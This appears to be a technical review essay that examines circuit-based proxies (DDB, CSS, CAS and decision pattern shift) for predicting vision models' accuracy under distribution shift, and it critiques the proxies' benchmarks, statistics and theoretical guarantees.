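The simplest proxy for accuracy under distribution shift is accuracy on labelled images from the original source. It doesn't use the new images, and *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) warns that architectures with high accuracy on the original source may not keep their advantage on shifted images.

Other proxies use the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) adjusts for models that are generally too confident. If a model gets 90% of source images right, ATC finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of all source images. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 70% of the new images, ATC predicts 70% accuracy. Another method, ALine-D, needs several models and estimates accuracy from how often they agree on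 the new images.

These methods fail when a model is confidently wrong. If it labels drawings of zebras "horse" with 95% confidence, ATC will probably count them as correct. Circuit-based proxies are meant to detect that the network computed its answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks normal.

### Two scores from edge weights

Peng and colleagues derive two scores from the edges of a vision transformer, Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) for choosing a model and Circuit Shift Score (CSS) for monitoring one. According to an online summary of *Inside-Out*, EAP-IG weights each edge using KL divergence, which doesn't require labels. Removed edges take their average value over the data set instead of values from inpainted copies. This suits unlabelled images, because cutting out an object requires knowing which object matters.

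DDB compares how much the network depends on its deep layers with how much it depends on its shallow ones. In a simplified version, if the edges from deep layers have a total weight of 6 and those from shallow layers have a total weight of 2, the ratio is 3. Models with higher DDB tended to be more accurate on the new images.

*Layer by layer, module by module* reports that the deeper layers of pretrained vision transformers become less useful when the new data differ from the pretraining data, so it isn't obvious that depending on deep layers should help. The two findings may still be compatible, since DDB uses the new images and a high value may mean that the deep layers still work on them.

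CSS measures the distance between a model's circuit on familiar images and its circuit on new ones. Peng and colleagues tried several distances, which can give different results for the same pair of circuits. For example, three edges might have weights of 5, 3 and 1 on familiar images, and 3, 5 and 1 on new ones. If the circuit keeps the top two edges, it contains the same edges both times, so the Jaccard distance is 0. But the first two edges have swapped ranks, so the rank correlation between the weights is only 0.5.

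EAP-IG may not be the best method for finding the circuits. In a benchmark on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 in the supplement to *Inside-Out*, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.33, compared with 0.10 for the learned mask UGS and 0.73 for random scores. These values need caution because the printed formula for faithfulness doesn't give a perfect circuit a score of 1. A circuit-based score can still be a useful proxy for accuracy if the circuit isn't very faithful, but it is then harder to interpret as a measure of the network's mechanism.

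### How much does DDB add?

The abstract reports that DDB and CSS outperform existing proxies by an average of 13.4% and 34.1%. An average over many proxies doesn't show how much DDB and CSS improve on the best simple one.

The plots in the supplement allow that comparison for PACS, a data set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Peng and colleagues trained models on one of these four domains and tested them on another, which gives 12 combinations. The averages below are calculated from the values printed on the plots. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight-line fit that predicts accuracy from the proxy.

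| Proxy | Average rank correlation | Average $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training domain | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Average confidence | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| ATC | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| DDB, best version | 0.90 | 0.86 |

DDB clearly improves on confidence. It also beats accuracy on the training domain in 10 of the 12 combinations, but usually only slightly, and the other two versions of DDB only match this baseline on average. The gain in $R^2$ is larger, so DDB may be more useful for estimating how far apart two models are than for deciding which is better.

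The choice of models also makes high correlations easier to reach. Peng and colleagues used six starting points, including random weights and several kinds of pretraining. On PACS, models from the two weakest starting points averaged 20% and 24% accuracy on new domains, while the other four groups averaged 66–70%. If the groups are equally large, a proxy that separates the weak third from the rest but orders the models randomly within each part has a rank correlation with accuracy of about 0.67.

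Choosing among the good models is a harder test. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, averaged 96.6% on their training domain and 67.7% on the others. Models that started from OpenAI's CLIP averaged 92.1% and 69.5%. Selecting by training-domain accuracy would therefore pick the wrong group. Reporting DDB's correlation within the four strong groups would show whether selecting by DDB avoids such mistakes.

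Peng and colleagues also tested DDB on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. For one new hospital in Camelyon17, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for accuracy on the familiar hospitals, so the best simple proxy varies between data sets. On Terra Incognita, even the best group of models averaged only 34% accuracy at new locations. Even a proxy that ranked these models perfectly would not show that none of them is good enough to use.

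### Monitoring a model after deployment

For CSS, Peng and colleagues kept one model per data set and tried to rank sets of new images by the model's accuracy on them. They used PACS, Camelyon17, ImageNet and FMoW, a collection of satellite images.

The PACS test provides less evidence than its nine test sets suggest. The model was trained on sketches, and the researchers made the test sets by randomly splitting each of the other three domains into three parts. Parts of the same domain should give almost the same accuracy. A score that orders the three domains correctly, but orders the parts within each domain at random, has an average rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy. There is a one in six chance of ordering three domains correctly by guessing. Camelyon17 is a better test because its 34 test sets are separate slides.

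A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Peng and colleagues set it using artificially altered images, including stylised pictures and six corruptions such as fog and noise. Three of these corruptions (frost, snow and defocus blur) also account for 15 of the 27 ImageNet test sets. Those 15 sets therefore can't show how well the threshold would work for an unfamiliar kind of change.

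Small batches are another problem, because circuits vary more between small samples, as Żukowska and colleagues found with Vi-CD. A circuit from 30 new images may look unusual only because the sample is small. As with re-discovery, the distance needs a baseline, which here comes from random batches of 30 familiar images.

### The Circuit Alignment Score

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) try to choose a model for out-of-distribution (OOD) data without any images from the new domain. Their Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is based on two ways a model can fail. The circuit for a class may change from one domain to another, or the circuits for different classes may become alike.

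They extract a circuit for each class in each training domain and compare every circuit from one domain with every circuit from another. The entry $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and class $j$ in the other. The score is the average similarity for the same class minus the average for different classes:

$$\text{CAS} = \bar{S}_{\text{same}} - \bar{S}_{\text{different}}$$

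With $c$ classes, the first average covers the matrix's $c$ diagonal entries and the second covers the other $c(c-1)$. Here is an invented example with three classes.

| | Dog sketches | Horse sketches | Guitar sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog photographs** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Horse photographs** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Guitar photographs** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The diagonal entries average (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 = 0.7. The other six entries add up to 1.2 and average 0.2, so CAS is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The table also shows where the model may go wrong, since the circuit for photographs of horses is nearly as similar to the one for sketches of dogs as to the one for sketches of horses.

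A graph kernel computes the similarity by comparing the structure of the two graphs. The default kernel counts the small branching patterns they share. On PACS, CAS averaged 0.62 between photographs and paintings but 0.28 between photographs and sketches, which matches how different the pictures look.

### "From weights alone" still requires labelled images

Calculating CAS requires labelled pictures of every class from at least two domains, although the abstract raises the possibility of predicting accuracy "from a trained model's weights alone". Banerjee and colleagues use these pictures to find the circuits. For dogs, they set one component at a time to zero and measure how far the dog logit falls on pictures of dogs. It would be more accurate to say that CAS needs no images from the domain where people will use the model.

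The method also changes the network. Banerjee and colleagues freeze a pretrained network, insert small trainable modules called adapters at three depths, and train only these and the final classifier. In ViT-B/16, the nodes of a circuit are adapter neurons and attention heads at those depths. An edge measures how much switching off one node changes the average activation of a later one. This effect includes every route between the two nodes, so a CAS edge, unlike an edge in Vi-CD, isn't a single connection through the residual stream.

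The search also takes a lot of computation. Banerjee and colleagues count about 2,400 forward passes per class for ViT-B/16. If every class and domain needs its own search, that comes to about 50,000 passes for the three training domains of PACS and about four million for five domains of DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Scoring edges with EAP-IG, as Peng and colleagues do, takes only a few forward and backward passes per batch.

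### Results for 48 models

Banerjee and colleagues' main test covered 48 combinations of four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. One training method was ordinary, and the other three encourage a model to behave consistently across domains. They trained on all but one domain and compared CAS with accuracy on the domain left out. CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how similar two sets of activations are.

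| Proxy | Uses images from the new domain? | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | No | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on training domains | No | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| ALine-D | Yes | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ATC | Yes | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| CKA | No | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

CAS also did well when the researchers held the architecture or the training method fixed, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, so it does more than separate strong architectures from weak ones. Its practical advantage over source accuracy is smaller than the correlations suggest. For cartoons, being sure of including the best model would require testing the top five by CAS, compared with the top seven by source accuracy and the top 18 by ATC.

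Banerjee and colleagues also measured how much circuits vary without any shift. On PACS, circuits from different samples of one domain had an average dissimilarity of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different domains, so sampling variation can't explain most of the difference between domains. Subtracting this variation from the score raised the correlation with accuracy by 0.03 to 0.05.

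However, the researchers seem to have chosen the circuit size using labels from the new domains. Their defaults are the 30 most important neurons per layer for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet, the sizes at which CAS correlated best with accuracy on those domains. Someone without labels couldn't choose the size this way. With 30 neurons per layer on every dataset, the correlation would be 0.78 on Office-Home and between 0.65 and 0.70 on DomainNet. CAS would still correlate better than source accuracy, but by a smaller margin.

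It is also unclear which accuracies CAS predicts. According to a footnote, the true accuracies come from the repository of DomainBed, a shared benchmark, but according to the main text, they were measured on the domain left out of training. If they came from earlier training runs, the circuits and the accuracies would belong to different networks. In another table, average accuracy on PACS rises from 68% to 78% as the circuit grows from 5 to 164 neurons per layer. The size of a circuit can't affect the full network's accuracy, so these figures may be the accuracies of the circuits instead.

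Some of the averages don't match either. The six DomainNet results average 0.76, not the reported 0.79, and the paper's noise analysis gives 0.725 before correction. All three are above 0.62, so the ranking of methods doesn't depend on which is right.

### What the theorem guarantees

Banerjee and colleagues call CAS a "provably consistent predictor" of robustness. The proof covers how reliably one can rank two models by CAS after measuring it on a limited number of domains.

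Suppose model A has a higher average CAS than model B over all possible domains. Let $m$ be that gap, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the difference between their scores from one domain to another. If one draws $M$ domains independently, the probability of putting the models in the wrong order satisfies

$$P(\text{wrong order}) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gap of 0.05, the bound is $0.01/(M \times 0.0025)$, or $4/M$. For 10 domains it is 0.4, and for 100 domains it is 0.04.

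The experiments used three domains for PACS and Office-Home and five for DomainNet. For three domains, the bound in this example is 1.33, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The real risk is probably lower than the bound. If the differences follow a normal distribution, it is about 19% for three domains and 6% for ten. But the domains in these benchmarks aren't independent draws from a large population, because people chose them and the models trained on them.

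Banerjee and colleagues report that errors fall with more domains, as the theorem predicts. Some of this fall is automatic, because they count errors against the ranking from all the available domains, so the error is zero by definition once they use them all.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't involve accuracy. It applies Chebyshev's inequality to an average, and the same bound would hold for any score with a limited range, even a useless one. To get from CAS to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher average accuracy always has a higher average CAS. They say that they haven't proved this and that their support for it is the correlations. A correlation of 0.88 means the assumption doesn't hold exactly for the measured scores, and they attribute most of the reversals to models with very similar accuracies.

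### Why should a change in structure affect accuracy?

The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues differed in structure but did the same job. If a network recognises dogs in photographs with one circuit and dogs in sketches with another that works equally well, CAS will fall even though accuracy doesn't.

Banerjee and colleagues try to connect structure to accuracy with a proof about perfect models. They argue that if a network is always right, its circuits for one class must be alike in every domain and different from those for other classes. But in the proof, two circuits count as alike if they differ only by "functionally redundant rerouting". Elsewhere, they criticise CKA for failing to detect rerouting and require CAS to detect it. A similarity measure can't both ignore rerouting and detect it. The default kernel compares structure, so it may give a perfect network a low score.

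The proof also assumes that, for every class, some pictures could belong to either domain, which is hardly true of photographs and pencil sketches. Even if we accept this assumption, the proof shows only that same-class similarity exceeds cross-class similarity in a perfect network. It doesn't follow that a network with 80% accuracy has a higher CAS than one with 70%.

A high score doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Suppose a network recognises cows by the grass around them. If every training domain has grass, the circuit for cows may be stable and distinct from the others. CAS will then be high, but the network will still fail on cows at the beach.

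The correlation might be high anyway, for two reasons. First, harmless rerouting may lower all models' scores by similar amounts, which would leave their order unchanged. Second, a training method that makes features more similar across domains should raise CAS and may separately raise accuracy on a new domain. CAS would then be a good proxy for that accuracy within this set of training methods, but it might not work for models that differ in other ways.

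The published correlations suggest that CAS provides information beyond source accuracy, which takes less compute to measure. CAS has a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the new domain, compared with 0.73 for source accuracy. If CAS and source accuracy had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, CAS would still have a correlation of about 0.72 with accuracy on the new domain among models with equal source accuracy. The 0.8 is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't report that correlation.

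The benefit may also come from using classes rather than circuits. CAS separates same-class from cross-class similarity, while CKA compares all the activations together. CKA is also meant to compare two representations of the same images, but different domains contain different images. A fairer baseline would average the activations for each class in each domain and apply the CAS formula to those averages. If this predicted accuracy as well as CAS, extracting circuits would be unnecessary.

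One could test whether the structural changes matter by replacing each similarity in the matrix with a transfer result, such as how often the dog circuit from photographs agrees with the full network on sketches of dogs. Harmless rerouting would not affect the new matrix, and one could then check whether it predicts accuracy better than CAS.

Anani and colleagues compared two ways of extracting circuits from the same networks. Their certified circuits had the largest gains in both accuracy and overlap after re-discovery on the same two data sets, OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. This links circuit structure to performance, but it doesn't show that networks with more stable circuits are more accurate, because the comparison is between extraction methods, not networks.

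### Cheaper signals from inside the network

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, use the channels of convolutional networks instead of edges. For each image, they calculate how much each channel contributes to the logit of a class. They then compare this list of contributions with the average list for that class in the training data. If $p$ is the image's list and $\bar{p}$ the class average, the shift is

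$$\text{DPS} = 1 - \cos(p, \bar{p})$$

Suppose the average contributions of three channels for dogs are 4, 3 and 0. A new picture with contributions of 3, 4 and 0 has a shift of 0.04, while one with 0, 3 and 4 has a shift of 0.64. In a typical ResNet, the channel weights are the same for every image, so the measurement takes one forward pass.

Deng and colleagues compared this shift with the generalisation gap, the drop in performance from training to test data. Nearly all the correlations between the two were above 0.8 on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They also found that the shift tended to be larger for images from other domains than for ordinary test images.

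The formula uses the image's true class, which is a problem for monitoring because it requires labels. Using the true class also makes a high correlation easier to get. The contributions add up approximately to the logit, so an image that the network misclassifies will often have unusual contributions for its true class. One could use the predicted class instead, but if the network mistakes a zebra for a horse, the contributions may look normal for a horse. Deng and colleagues' correlations don't show how well that version would work.

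Beigelman and Freiman (2026), in *LogitDynamics*, try to detect individual errors in vision transformers by following how the evidence for each class develops from layer to layer. The method also takes a single forward pass. Unlike DDB and CAS, it assesses single predictions instead of ranking models. A monitor could still average its results over a batch, which would make it a natural alternative to CSS.

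How much any of these signals adds may depend on the size of the shift. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) ranks vision-language models by the cues they rely on. This ranking worked well when the estimated shift was above about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on a benchmark with a smaller shift, error on the source data was the better predictor. A good validation set may therefore be enough for someone who expects only slightly different images.

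*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that detailed accounts of mechanisms, such as circuits, often give no useful warning of failure, and proposes measuring overall properties of a network's representations instead. DDB and CSS partly avoid this criticism because they reduce the circuit to one number, but in doing so they lose the detail that would explain why a model is likely to fail.

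### Has anyone replicated these results?

Banerjee and colleagues came closest to replicating *Inside-Out* by including DDB and CSS in their comparison. The table shows the rank correlations for vision transformers.

| Proxy | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDB | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| CSS | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| CAS | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

DDB's result on PACS is close to the 0.90 calculated from its supplement. Its result on DomainNet is much weaker, about the same as the 0.62 for source accuracy across all 48 models. The comparison also ranks models by CSS, which Peng and colleagues designed to track one model as the images change, so the comparison doesn't replicate the monitoring result.

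The differences between the three scores on PACS may be due to chance. The set of 48 models seems to include only 12 vision transformers, and with 12 models a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.67 and 0.97. Banerjee and colleagues were also testing rivals to their own method.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests a related idea in language models. It post-trains a model so that fewer edges carry a behaviour, then uses the circuit's margin between two answers to rank the original model's errors. The median AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for the condensed circuits and 0.65 for ordinary circuits of the same size. But the original model's own margin would score 1, because it defines which answers count as errors. So the experiment measures how well a small circuit tracks the full model, not whether circuits can predict accuracy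 on new data without labels. No one outside the group that proposed CAS seems to have tested it yet.
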